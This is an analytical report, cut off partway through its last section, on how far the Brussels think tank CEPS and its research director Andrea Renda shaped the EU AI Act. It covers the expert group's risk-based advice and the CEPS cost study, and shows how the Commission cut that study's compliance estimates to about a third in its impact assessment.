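# How far CEPS influenced EU law on artificial intelligence

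## What is CEPS, and what would show that it influenced the AI Act?

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a think tank in Brussels that studies European Union (EU) policy. It was founded in 1983, is a non-profit association under Belgian law, and works on most areas of EU policy, from finance and migration to energy and artificial intelligence (AI). According to CEPS, its money comes from membership fees, research projects, foundation grants and conference fees, and it has about 170 members from many industries and associations.

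CEPS took part in preparing the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. Andrea Renda, now CEPS's director of research, sat on the expert group that advised the European Commission, according to AI World's short biography, *Andrea Renda*. CEPS also led a study that gave the Commission cost estimates. It is harder to establish whether any of this changed the law.

The cost study was contract research, in which a client sets the questions, pays for the work and receives a report. CEPS's *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* was carried out under a framework contract with DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. It consisted of a literature review, an analysis of replies to a public consultation, and cost assessments with focus groups and expert interviews. In a policy paper, by contrast, the researchers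 argue for what they think the EU should do. CEPS "does not take positions on issues", so the recommendations in such a paper are the researchers' own. But the distinction between CEPS's views and its researchers' views is less clear than that rule suggests, since CEPS also describes its members as sounding boards for "our policy recommendations".

### How the AI Act became law

The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the risk that a use of AI poses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and the rest to none. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, the kind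 behind chatbots.

| Date | Step | Who decides | Opening for a think tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The Commission appoints 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI | The Commission chooses the members; the group only advises | A seat in the group |
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes a White Paper, a consultation document that sets out its approach | The Commission | Earlier papers; a reply to the consultation |
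| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, together with an impact assessment | The Commission | A contract to supply evidence |
| 2021 to 2023 | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU amend the proposal and negotiate | Parliament and Council jointly | Papers, briefings, meetings |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, and the work of applying it begins | The Commission, national authorities and standards bodies | Contracts and advice on guidance |

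CEPS has no vote at any of these steps, so it can only influence the law through the people who do. What it can offer them changes as the text becomes more settled.

Before the European Commission proposes a law, the responsible department collects advice, consults the public and writes an impact assessment, a staff document that compares policy options and estimates their effects. According to the Commission, its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, issues an opinion on every draft impact assessment. The Board's members are specialists in method. According to a note on the Board published by the European Ombudsman, deep knowledge of the subject is left to the departments that write the assessments. This gives an outside contractor some room to influence an assessment, because a department that lacks its own figures can buy them, and the Board will look mainly at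 the contractor's method.

The proposal then goes to Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council, where ministers of the member states sit. Both must approve an identical text before it becomes law, as the European Parliament explains. Much of the negotiation happens in trilogues, informal meetings between representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. These meetings usually lead to early agreement. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 86% of proposals adopted at first reading in the 2019–2024 term, compared with 89% in the previous term. Influence is hard to trace in trilogues because informal meetings leave a thinner record than public debates.

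Parliament and the Council can also add provisions that the Commission never proposed. They added the chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*, a guide to the Act's timetable. A think tank could therefore have influenced the final law without influencing the April 2021 proposal.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules followed on 2 August 2026. The rules on AI models became enforceable the same day, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was pressing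 OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

The rules for high-risk systems were also due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in a simplification package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. On 16 June 2026 Parliament adopted at first reading a text that its negotiators had already agreed with the Council, as is typical of trilogues (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

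Stand-alone high-risk AI systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote. The law that set these deadlines also added a ninth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

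Parliament and the Council explained the delay in the recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They said that technical standards, national authorities and inspection arrangements were late, resulting in "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The European Parliamentary Research Service records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard under the Act came out only in October 2026.

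The study that CEPS led estimated the cost of meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. Because of the delay, no firm has to meet those requirements as of December 2026, so the estimates cannot yet be checked against real compliance costs under the Act.

### Presence, match and difference

People who write that a think tank "shaped" a law may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

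- *Presence*: CEPS's people or documents were in the room. A membership list or a contract is enough to prove it.
- *Match*: an official text or choice cites CEPS's work or agrees with it. A reader can check this by laying the two texts side by side.
- *Difference*: the outcome would have been something else without CEPS. Nobody can rerun the years from 2018 to 2024 without CEPS in them, so the evidence has to come from ruling out other explanations. Had the Commission settled on the idea already? Did many others ask for the same thing? Did a draft change after CEPS's contribution arrived?

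In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür follows the standard view in defining influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its own preferences. This definition fits CEPS awkwardly because CEPS disclaims institutional positions, and a cost estimate could push a decision in a direction that nobody at CEPS wanted. For contract research, it makes more sense to set preferences aside and ask only whether the work changed the outcome.

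### How political scientists measure influence

Dür reviews three methods. One is process tracing, in which a researcher follows a decision from what a group wanted, through its contacts with officials, to the final text. Maria Green Cowles used it in 1995 to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles pointed to the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. Done well, the method lets a researcher weigh rival explanations one by one.

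Process tracing can miss lobbying that happens in private, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that none took place. Interviews are a poor substitute for the missing evidence, because lobbyists like to claim impact and officials like to claim independence. Process tracing also provides no standard for judging how much influence is a lot. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that succeeded in preventing a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The study's author still rated the forum as not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. The same dispute could easily arise over CEPS, since a cost study mostly deals with technical questions.

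Researchers can also ask the participants who had influence, usually in a survey. This is cheap, and the answers may cover influence through channels that no document records. But it measures reputation for influence rather than influence itself. In EU trade policy, for example, campaign groups credit business with great power, while business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups. Organisations that rate themselves may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. A think tank's own account of its impact should be treated with the same caution, especially if it has fee-paying members to keep.

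The remaining method compares what each actor asked for with what the law finally contained. It can detect influence even when every contact was secret, because the result should still be visible in the text. Its main weakness is that a match may be a coincidence. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and others. All types of actor voiced concerns about AI and supported EU regulation with mandatory requirements of some kind, although business wanted laxer rules than the rest. Having recommended binding rules in 2020 is therefore weak evidence of influence on the Act, because almost everybody else did the same. A match on a detail that few others asked for is much stronger evidence.

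Researchers can refine this method by comparing every possible pair of actors to see whose position was closer to the final decision. For 505 actors, that means 127,260 pairs. The researchers must still judge separately whether the closer actor caused the result or merely had powerful allies.

Because process tracing tends to understate influence and comparison tends to overstate it, Dür recommends combining them. For CEPS, this means first looking for matches, then tracing each idea back to its source. If no trace is found, CEPS may still have had influence. A group that got what it wanted in the Commission's proposal also has no reason to lobby afterwards. The expert group and the cost study both came before the proposal of April 2021, so a record showing little activity by CEPS during the negotiations would not prove much either way.

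### What officials do with research

Even if tracing shows that officials read and cited a CEPS document, the document may have changed nothing. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguishes three ways that bureaucracies use research. They may use it to make decisions (instrumental use), to defend an existing position against opponents (substantiating use), or to gain authority by showing that they consult experts and so deserve their powers (legitimizing use).

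A citation cannot distinguish between these, because it would read the same in each case. Suppose an impact assessment contains the sentence "An external study puts the cost at €10,000 per system, which is proportionate." The officials may have been undecided between a strict and a lenient option, and the figure may have persuaded them to choose the strict one. They may have chosen the strict option a year earlier and needed a number to show to critics in industry. Or they may have cared little about the number and wanted a respected institute's name in the document.

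Research that officials use only to justify a choice can still make a difference if critics would have defeated the choice without it. But this is a different claim from saying that the research led officials to make the choice, and it requires evidence about the critics as well as the officials.

Boswell expects organisations judged on their results to use research to make decisions, and those judged on their statements and proposals to use it to gain authority. She studied the Commission's department for justice and immigration partly because it was a likely place to find the second use, so we cannot infer from her study how often DG CONNECT does the same. The balance may also have shifted since the Act came into force, because the Commission's AI Office now supervises the providers of general-purpose models itself. By Boswell's reasoning, it should have more need of research that helps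 it make decisions.

Boswell also explains how to tell these uses apart. Officials who use research to make decisions follow it closely and do not mind whether anyone notices. Those who want it to give them authority advertise it widely, and those who want support for a policy position publicise the parts that help. Publicity is a weak clue for the AI Act because the Commission routinely publishes its impact assessments. Dates are more useful, because a study cannot have been the source of the Commission's preferred option if that option appeared in an earlier document.

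Expert groups raise the same difficulty. According to Ideas on Europe's *The European Commission, Expert Groups, and the Policy Process*, the Commission sometimes convenes them because it lacks knowledge, and sometimes to signal support for a position it already prefers. The research for *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?* (2015) included a survey that asked more than 100 scientists who had sat on such committees which of Boswell's three uses they had perceived. Their answers are limited evidence, because members know what they told the Commission but are less well placed to know what its officials had decided before the first meeting.

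## Did Andrea Renda and CEPS give the Act its risk-based approach?

Renda could put ideas about risk to the Commission in two ways before it published the White Paper in February 2020. He sat on the expert group, which began work in June 2018 and delivered its advice on regulation a year later, and in February 2019 he published a CEPS report on how the EU should deal with AI. CEPS had another chance to do so after the White Paper, when the Commission paid it and two consultancies to analyse the replies to the paper.

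### What Renda proposed in 2019

The report came out of a task force of companies, academics, officials and campaigners, which Renda chaired and which met four times in 2018. CEPS charged its corporate members €1,500 to join and non-members €5,000, while campaign groups, trade unions and academics paid €300. In *Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, governance and policy challenges*, Renda (2019) made 44 recommendations on the task force's behalf, with the usual disclaimer that the views were the author's own. He aimed them at the draft ethics guidelines and coming policy advice of the expert group, of which he was a member.

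Renda objected that the draft guidelines listed principles without ranking them, and proposed three levels. "Lawful AI" would comply with existing EU law, such as the rules on privacy and non-discrimination. "Responsible AI" would add good practice, such as transparency and monitoring. "Sustainable AI" would also serve the United Nations' development goals. His key recommendation was to "require different levels of ethical alignment, depending on the use case". The lowest level would be enough for most uses, while the highest would apply to public services and public procurement, and perhaps to sectors such as healthcare.

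As in the Act, duties here vary with how a system is used, but Renda's levels do not measure risk. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that risk under the Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. Renda's levels rank how much good a system should do as well as how much harm it should avoid. His scheme could put a city's software for planning refuse collection on the top level because a public body bought it, although the software could do little harm. A private firm's software for sorting job applications might need to reach only the lowest level, whereas the Act treats it as high-risk.

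Renda also suggested that the guidelines list some prohibited uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and some "borderline" uses, including predictive policing, social credit scoring and untargeted facial recognition. The borderline uses could then be tried in pilot tests or regulatory sandboxes (trials under official supervision). These suggestions overlap little with the Act's bans. The Act does not cover military systems, and it bans social scoring outright.

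The task force's proposals differ most from the Act in legal force. The task force saw insufficient grounds for public certification or mandatory standards and preferred "monitored self-regulation", in which the Commission would promote voluntary guidelines, watch the market, and consider stronger measures only if the guidelines failed. Renda did recommend strict liability for AI products, and he wanted the Commission to embed risk analysis much more deeply in its rule-making. But that last recommendation concerns how officials should prepare laws, not whether a law should sort AI systems by risk and attach binding duties to each class.

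### What the expert group recommended

The expert group came much closer to the Act in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations* of June 2019. It advised that the kind, strength and timing of regulation should depend on the risk. Lawmakers, it said, should distinguish several classes of risk and respond more strongly where harm is more likely or more serious. For "unacceptable" risks it recommended precaution, and it wanted the public to decide through democratic debate which risks are unacceptable.

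Some of the group's more specific requests also reappear in the Act. ALLAI, an organisation whose three founders sat on the group, lists a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. According to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019), the group also wanted a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the group asked for binding duties, including traceability and oversight before use, to be considered for systems that significantly affect human lives.

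No known record attributes any passage of the recommendations to Renda, and AI World's biography of him mentions no drafting role. Drafting these passages would have given him a good claim to some credit for the Act. His 2019 report is not evidence that he drafted them, because it recommended something different on the most important point, whether the rules should be binding.

The partial record on the bans names people other than Renda. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando had been assigned to draft "red lines" for the ethics guidelines. Their list included state scoring of citizens. The group turned the red lines into milder "critical concerns" before publication. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who helped Metzinger with some of the text for the guidelines, reports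 that their efforts did not make it into the final version. So even proof that Renda had written a draft would not show that the group adopted it.

The European Commission describes the expert group's work as central to its approach to AI. This is some evidence that officials used the recommendations, although the Commission convened the 52 experts and so has an obvious reason to say it listened to them. EISMD, the institute behind the AI4People ethics forum, also claims credit. It traces the expert group's guidelines to a framework that AI4People presented in December 2018, and calls those guidelines the basis of the Act. Several of AI4People's scientific members sat on the expert group with Renda, which makes it even harder to separate one member's contribution from another's.

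### Did industry dominate the group?

If companies steered the expert group, its advice on risk may reflect what they wanted more than what academics or think tanks argued. The article *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* uses Renda as one of its examples. He held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute, from 2017 to 2020, including his whole time in the group. CEPS had dozens of corporate members, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and membership cost them €15,000 a year.

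Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, found that the group's output had deficits in framing, representation and expertise, and did not address who holds power over computing infrastructure. Metzinger called the group's guidelines "ethics washing". In an extract published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for an investment strategy.

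Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, defends its membership as deliberately broad. It included academics from several disciplines, consumer organisations, trade unions and other campaign groups as well as companies, and 44% of the members were women. Smuha argues that no one set of interests could impose its views, because the group adopted the ethics guidelines by consensus. Every member signed them, although each could have written a dissenting opinion. Members often did not split between industry and everyone else on some of the most disputed questions, such as whether to mention the risks of artificial general intelligence.

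This is a reasonable answer to the charge that companies dictated the text. It is a weaker answer to the charge that they kept the text from going further, because a consensus rule that stops companies from imposing wording also helps them resist wording that others propose.

Reactions to the June recommendations suggest that industry was comfortable with risk-based regulation. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a lobby for technology companies, disagreed with some of the recommendations but specifically praised those on regulation "based on proportionality and risk". The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat on the group, was less satisfied, and its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* said that the recommendations fell short of what human rights required. These reactions do not prove that companies wrote the passages on risk, but they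 do mean that the idea had large, well-funded supporters regardless of what CEPS did.

### From two classes to four levels

In the White Paper, the Commission proposed only two classes, high-risk and everything else. An AI application would count as high-risk if it was used both in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way that makes such risks likely. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system, which belongs to a risky sector but would not normally endanger anyone. As exceptions to this test, AI used for recruitment or for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, would always be high-risk.

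This approach was cruder than the expert group's recommendation, with fewer risk classes and no bans. Fourteen months later the Commission proposed a more elaborate one.

| | White Paper, February 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None, but a promise of public debate on remote biometric identification | Four practices, including social scoring by public authorities and harmful manipulation |
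| High-risk uses | Risky sector and risky use together, with a few exceptions | AI in certain regulated products, and listed uses in eight areas such as hiring, education and policing |
| Transparency | People should know when they are dealing with a machine | Specific duties for chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition |
| Everything else | Existing law and a voluntary label | Existing law and voluntary codes of conduct |

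The Commission had replaced the test of sector and use with lists. It had also added a level above high risk and another below it, making the four levels that the Act still has. But CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, complained that the limits of the banned uses were still fuzzy.

The support study came between the White Paper and the Commission's proposal. Renda led it, and according to CEPS its analysis of the White Paper consultation covered 18 free-text questions and the position papers respondents submitted. The researchers found that in 74 of 408 position papers (18%), respondents considered the term "high-risk" unclear or in need of improvement. They also reported that many respondents found a division into two classes too simple. The proposal met both complaints, at least formally, since it listed high-risk uses and had four risk levels instead of two.

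This is a better match than anything in the 2019 report, and the timing is right. But CEPS was reporting respondents' complaints, which the Commission could have read in the position papers it had received. An analyst who summarises hundreds of papers has some power, because officials may never open most of the originals and the summary determines which complaints look common. However, there is no evidence that officials learned of the problem from CEPS's summary or took it more seriously because of it, so CEPS cannot be credited with the change.

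The Commission may not have followed the consultation. Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that it disregarded the evidence it had gathered on several important points, including whether AI needed one general law or separate rules for each sector. If officials set aside the replies on that question, they may also have chosen four risk levels for reasons unrelated to the consultation.

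### Where else the idea could have come from

The support study also compared AI policy in different countries, which could have introduced officials to other ways of grading risk. They already knew of at least one, since the Commission had mentioned in its White Paper that the German Data Ethics Commission had called for a five-level system.

The German Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government, published its opinion in October 2019. It ranked systems in a pyramid by their potential for harm. Systems at the bottom had negligible potential for harm and needed no special rules. The higher levels added transparency duties, then approval before use, then continuous supervision, and the top level was a full or partial ban. The opinion called for the EU to put this into a binding regulation covering all sectors. This model matches the Act far more closely than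 Renda's three levels do, and the citation shows that European Commission officials knew of it before they wrote the proposal. They still chose two classes in the White Paper, so knowing about the German model was not enough to make them adopt it.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making took effect in April 2019. It requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire that places each system on one of four levels, according to its likely impact on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the environment. Departments have more duties at higher levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision.

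Existing EU law also provided models. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. EU law on medical devices sorts products into classes by risk and requires an outside body to check those in the higher-risk classes. The Commission based the Act's rules for high-risk systems on this kind of product safety law, including the conformity assessment and the CE mark, which manufacturers also put on toys and machinery. Commission officials had worked with such laws for decades, so they did not need to learn about them from CEPS.

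The evidence therefore supports the claim that Renda was in the expert group, but his views matched the Act's approach only in the broad sense that he wanted requirements to vary with the use of AI. The German experts, the Canadian government and much of industry wanted the same. The Commission did not follow the distinctive parts of his 2019 report, which were its tier for sustainable AI and its preference for self-regulation. There is no good evidence that CEPS made a difference here, since the Commission could have taken every element of the risk-based approach from other sources. Renda may have argued for the passages on risk inside the expert group and persuaded other members, but only drafts that name their writers or detailed minutes of the group's meetings could show that.

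## How much did the Commission's impact assessment rely on the CEPS study?

CEPS's part in the impact assessment is much easier to document than Renda's part in the expert group. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), officials named the support study as the source of their cost estimates and printed the study's figures. But they removed or reduced so many of those figures that their estimated cost for one high-risk system, €6,000 to €7,000, was about a third of the study's final estimate.

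### What the Commission ordered

The Commission's digital department ordered a study that analysed the replies to the White Paper, reviewed evidence that AI can harm safety and fundamental rights, compared AI policies in seven countries, and estimated what the planned rules would cost. Renda's team had 13 named authors, six from CEPS and seven from the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

CEPS estimated the cost of each of five requirements that the Commission had already listed in the White Paper. These applied to high-risk systems and covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The Commission had not yet settled which systems were high-risk, so CEPS also had to guess how much of the market the rules would cover, and it assumed 10%.

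### How the researchers calculated the cost

The researchers used the Standard Cost Model, which many governments use to estimate the burden of regulation. They split each requirement into tasks, such as checking data or holding a meeting, and took the time for each task from tables that the German government uses. They multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector, and added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

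For the information requirement, for example, CEPS and its partners counted 6,800 minutes of work, including 1,800 minutes for answering customers' questions. That is about 113 hours, which costs €3,627 at €32 an hour.

| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of that work | Extra staff, software and services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
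| Information | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of €170,000, which the researchers took as the cost of developing a typical AI system. They derived that cost from price ranges on a few companies' web pages. They thought the exact amount mattered little because they had asked experts to judge compliance costs as a share of development costs.

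They also assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, so a system costing €340,000 to develop would need twice as much spending on compliance as one costing €170,000, and a system costing €17,000 would need a tenth as much. This probably understates the burden on cheap systems, since reading the law takes about as long for a small project as for a large one.

Some other choices also kept the estimate low. Experts at a workshop objected that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, but the researchers kept it as a fair average for the whole EU. They also left out the cost of outside legal advice because it varies so much between firms.

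The researchers then allowed for work that firms would do even without the law, using what they called a business-as-usual factor. They had no measurements of this, so they assumed that existing practice would save the best-prepared sector, information technology, at most half of the cost. They gave other sectors smaller savings according to how much data they use. Transport, with about 11% of the IT sector's data intensity, started with a saving of 5.6%. The researchers assumed that the other sectors would then partly or fully catch up, which raised the average saving from 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. This reduced the cost per system from €29,277 to €18,629, or 11% of the development cost.

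The 36% therefore combines existing good practice with learning that the researchers expected to happen after the law took effect, which they assumed would be in 2022. Firms now have until at least December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements, so much of that learning cannot have happened on the model's schedule.

The researchers estimated separately what it would cost firms to prove that they comply. One route is a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how a firm develops and checks its products. For a firm without one, they put the initial cost at €193,000 to €330,050, including an information security system, outside audits and the paperwork for one product. Upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year. A firm that already had a quality management system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 to adapt it and have it audited. (The study's table has the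 column headings for these two cases the wrong way round, but its text is clear.)

These are the largest costs per firm in the study. They come mainly from only two interviews, both with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees. Six of the 11 experts who answered a survey at a workshop considered his figures the most realistic.

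### How the Commission reduced the figures

The European Commission printed the five estimates to the nearest euro, then left two of them out of its total. It left out robustness and accuracy because a firm that sells AI already has to make sure its product works. It left out human oversight because that cost falls mainly on the users of a system rather than its supplier. The two items made up 63% of the study's total.

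The other three requirements came to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to about €10,000. It then deducted about a third for costs that companies would incur anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000. It said this was 4 to 5% of the cost of developing a €170,000 system, but the correct share is 3.5 to 4.1%.

The argument about robustness is reasonable for basic accuracy tests, since few customers would buy a product that does not work. It is weaker for some of the other work the researchers included, such as testing a system against deliberate attacks, hiring outside security experts and keeping the results for later inspection. A recruitment firm could sell software that works well enough for its customers without doing any of this.

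The Commission reported the cost of oversight separately, as €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each user, but left it out of its estimate for the whole economy. Elsewhere in the same document, the Commission wrote that it makes no economic difference whether the developer or the user bears a cost, because developers pass their costs on, and by that reasoning the estimate should have included oversight.

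The Commission also deducted more from suppliers' costs than the study's method allowed. The study's figures put those costs at €21,513 per system, excluding human oversight. The Commission removed about 68% of that by treating all robustness costs as business as usual and deducting a third from the rest. The researchers had assumed a saving of at most 50%, even for the best-prepared sector.

Applying each rate to the same market shows the effect most clearly. The Commission's upper estimate of AI investment in the EU in 2025 was €65 billion, rounded from the study's projection. If 10% of that went to high-risk systems, the rules would cover €6.5 billion. Neither document contains the comparison below, which was calculated for this report from their figures.

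| Estimate | Share of development cost | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Study, all five requirements | 17.2% | €1.12 billion |
| Study, after the 36% business-as-usual reduction | 11.0% | €712 million |
| The three requirements that the Commission kept, before any reduction | 6.3% | €412 million |
| Commission's published rate | 4 to 5% | €260 million to €325 million |

The Commission itself assumed that 5 to 15% of systems would be high-risk, and published a cost range of €100 million to €500 million. It called this a maximum and expected the real cost to be lower, but the range is not a true maximum because it leaves out the costs of legal advice and oversight.

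The Commission presumed that firms needing an outside assessment already had a quality management system, and this assumption made an even larger difference for individual firms. Makers of regulated products such as machinery often have one, because existing safety law requires it. For suppliers of facial recognition in public places, the Commission argued that no customer would risk its reputation on a product without proper quality control.

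This presumption is doubtful for small software firms. The researchers had noted that many companies selling only software had to certify a quality management system for the first time under the EU's medical device rules. The study put the cost at over €100,000 even for firms that already had a system, whereas the Commission gave no price for adapting one. The Commission gave only a daily rate for the initial audit, €1,000 to €2,000, without saying how many days an audit would take, though the study's figures imply 21 to 42.

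### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board asks for an explanation

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's quality-control body, rejected the first draft of the impact assessment in December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), which contains both of the Board's opinions, the draft did not make clear how the Act would fit with planned liability rules or what each policy option would involve. The Board also could not tell how large the costs would be for the regulated systems, or whether those costs would keep small firms out of the market.

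The department rewrote the cost section and added an analysis of what firms would do without the law. It resubmitted the draft in February 2021. The Board gave a positive opinion in March but still found that the department had not justified its cost levels or shown their sources. It asked the department to explain in detail where and why its costs "deviate from the supporting study".

The department answered most of this request in an annex to the final version. It said it had rounded the figures because the method could not support estimates to the nearest euro. It also defended leaving out robustness, counting oversight separately and omitting the cost of a new quality management system. On the last point it went further than in the main text, arguing that suppliers of high-risk AI "in general" already had such systems.

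The annex does not explain every difference. For example, the researchers described the €29,277 as an annual cost, but the Commission listed its €6,000 to €7,000 as a one-off cost per system. Nor does the annex explain why firms with an existing quality management system would avoid the €117,750 to €174,800 that the researchers expected them to pay.

The tables attached to the March opinion show that the draft already contained the cost figure of €6,000 to €7,000. After the Board's criticism, the department therefore kept its figure and added reasons for it without recalculating it.

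The Board did get a more candid answer about small firms. The Commission first wrote that the requirements would not create a barrier to market entry for these firms. In a passage added after the March opinion, it admitted that free advice and lower fees would not fully offset the costs, and that the remaining costs might discourage some small firms from entering certain markets.

### The dispute over the figures

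The Commission published the study on 21 April 2021, the same day it proposed the Act, so critics could use the figures that officials had left out. The compliance news service DataGuidance reported in a headline that complying would cost 17% of total AI investment. That was misleading because the 17% applied only to systems covered by the requirements, and only before the business-as-usual reduction.

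Later in 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS publicly disputed the estimate. The CEPS study's higher projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to nearly the same figure, €31.3 billion, if the requirements apply to every AI system in the EU and firms already do none of the work. Under the study's assumptions that 10% of systems are high-risk and that firms already do some of the work, the cost over the same five years is €2.4 billion.

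Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, used the cost of quality management instead. He argued that it would cut profits by 40% at a small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. This implies a cost of about €400,000, close to the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system plus a year of upkeep (€401,450).

Voss chose the most expensive case. Most of his €400,000 would be a one-off cost, and part of it would be fees for outside auditors. Under the Commission's proposal, suppliers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, could check their own compliance and avoid those fees. Without them, the initial costs listed in the study still total €124,900 to €224,900 for a firm starting from scratch. These suppliers would also need a quality management system, so Voss had found a real gap in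 the Commission's estimate, though he exaggerated its size for many firms.

The study also served as a starting point outside the EU. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticised it for calculating only total compliance costs. It said these totals could not show whether small firms would suffer more than large ones, how much of the cost consumers would pay, or how regulation would affect trust in AI.

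When the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, it warned that late preparations for them could significantly increase compliance costs. That argument holds whether the original estimate was €7,000 or €29,000 per system, so the proposed delay does not show that either the study or the Commission had the cost right.

### Did the study affect what the Commission proposed?

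The impact assessment compared a voluntary label, separate laws for particular uses of AI, binding rules for high-risk systems, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission preferred binding rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It had already favoured binding rules for high-risk systems in the White Paper of February 2020, and in July 2020 it published a list of options that included them. The researchers held their workshop on compliance costs on 28 September, so their estimates cannot have been the source of the idea.

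The study's cost estimates could still have led the Commission to change its mind, but the comparison between options hardly depended on them. The Commission applied the same cost per system to high-risk AI and to all AI, so regulating everything would cost many times more than regulating 5 to 15% of the market, whether compliance took 4% or 17% of development costs. The Commission also kept the most expensive requirements, human oversight and robustness, which made up most of the study's total.

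The Commission did use other parts of the study. It reprinted the market projections and compared its figures with some of the same benchmarks, such as the cost of certifying a laptop. Its summary of the White Paper consultation repeats the researchers' counts, often in nearly the same words. When the Board asked for lessons from the United States, China and South Korea, the department added an overview of foreign policies that covers all six non-EU countries in the study. These uses saved officials a great deal of work, but they aren't evidence that the study led them to change a rule.

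The study may have had more effect on who checks high-risk systems. The researchers warned that qualified outside assessors were in "extremely short supply", and the Commission proposed outside assessment for only some high-risk systems. But many companies and business associations had already asked for self-assessment, so the warning may not be why the Commission limited outside assessment.

The Commission used the study more to support its policy than to choose it. It decided for itself what to regulate, which costs to count and how large a burden to report. Apart from rounding, the main changes that officials made to the study's estimates all lowered the reported burden on suppliers, as one would expect from a department defending a decision. However, the department gave reasons for most of the changes and published the original figures. CEPS and its partners supplied the data and the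 method, and the department would have struggled to satisfy the Board without some such estimate. But the cost model was a standard one, and another contractor could have applied it to the same five requirements.

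## Did CEPS change the law after 2021, compared with lobbies and other think tanks?

After the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, Parliament and the Council had to decide on it. CEPS could no longer supply evidence for the first draft, so its researchers wrote papers on how to amend the text. Companies, campaign groups and universities did the same.

Renda also advised EU policymakers while they negotiated the Act, according to his introduction on Euractiv's podcast *The Tech Brief*. This is evidence that he was involved, but the introduction did not include whom he advised or what he told them.

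### Citations of CEPS after April 2021

Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) summarised the law and the debate around it for the European Parliament's research service. The main text cites CEPS in one sentence, which credits it and "other economists" with challenging the Center for Data Innovation's estimate that the Act would cost €31 billion.

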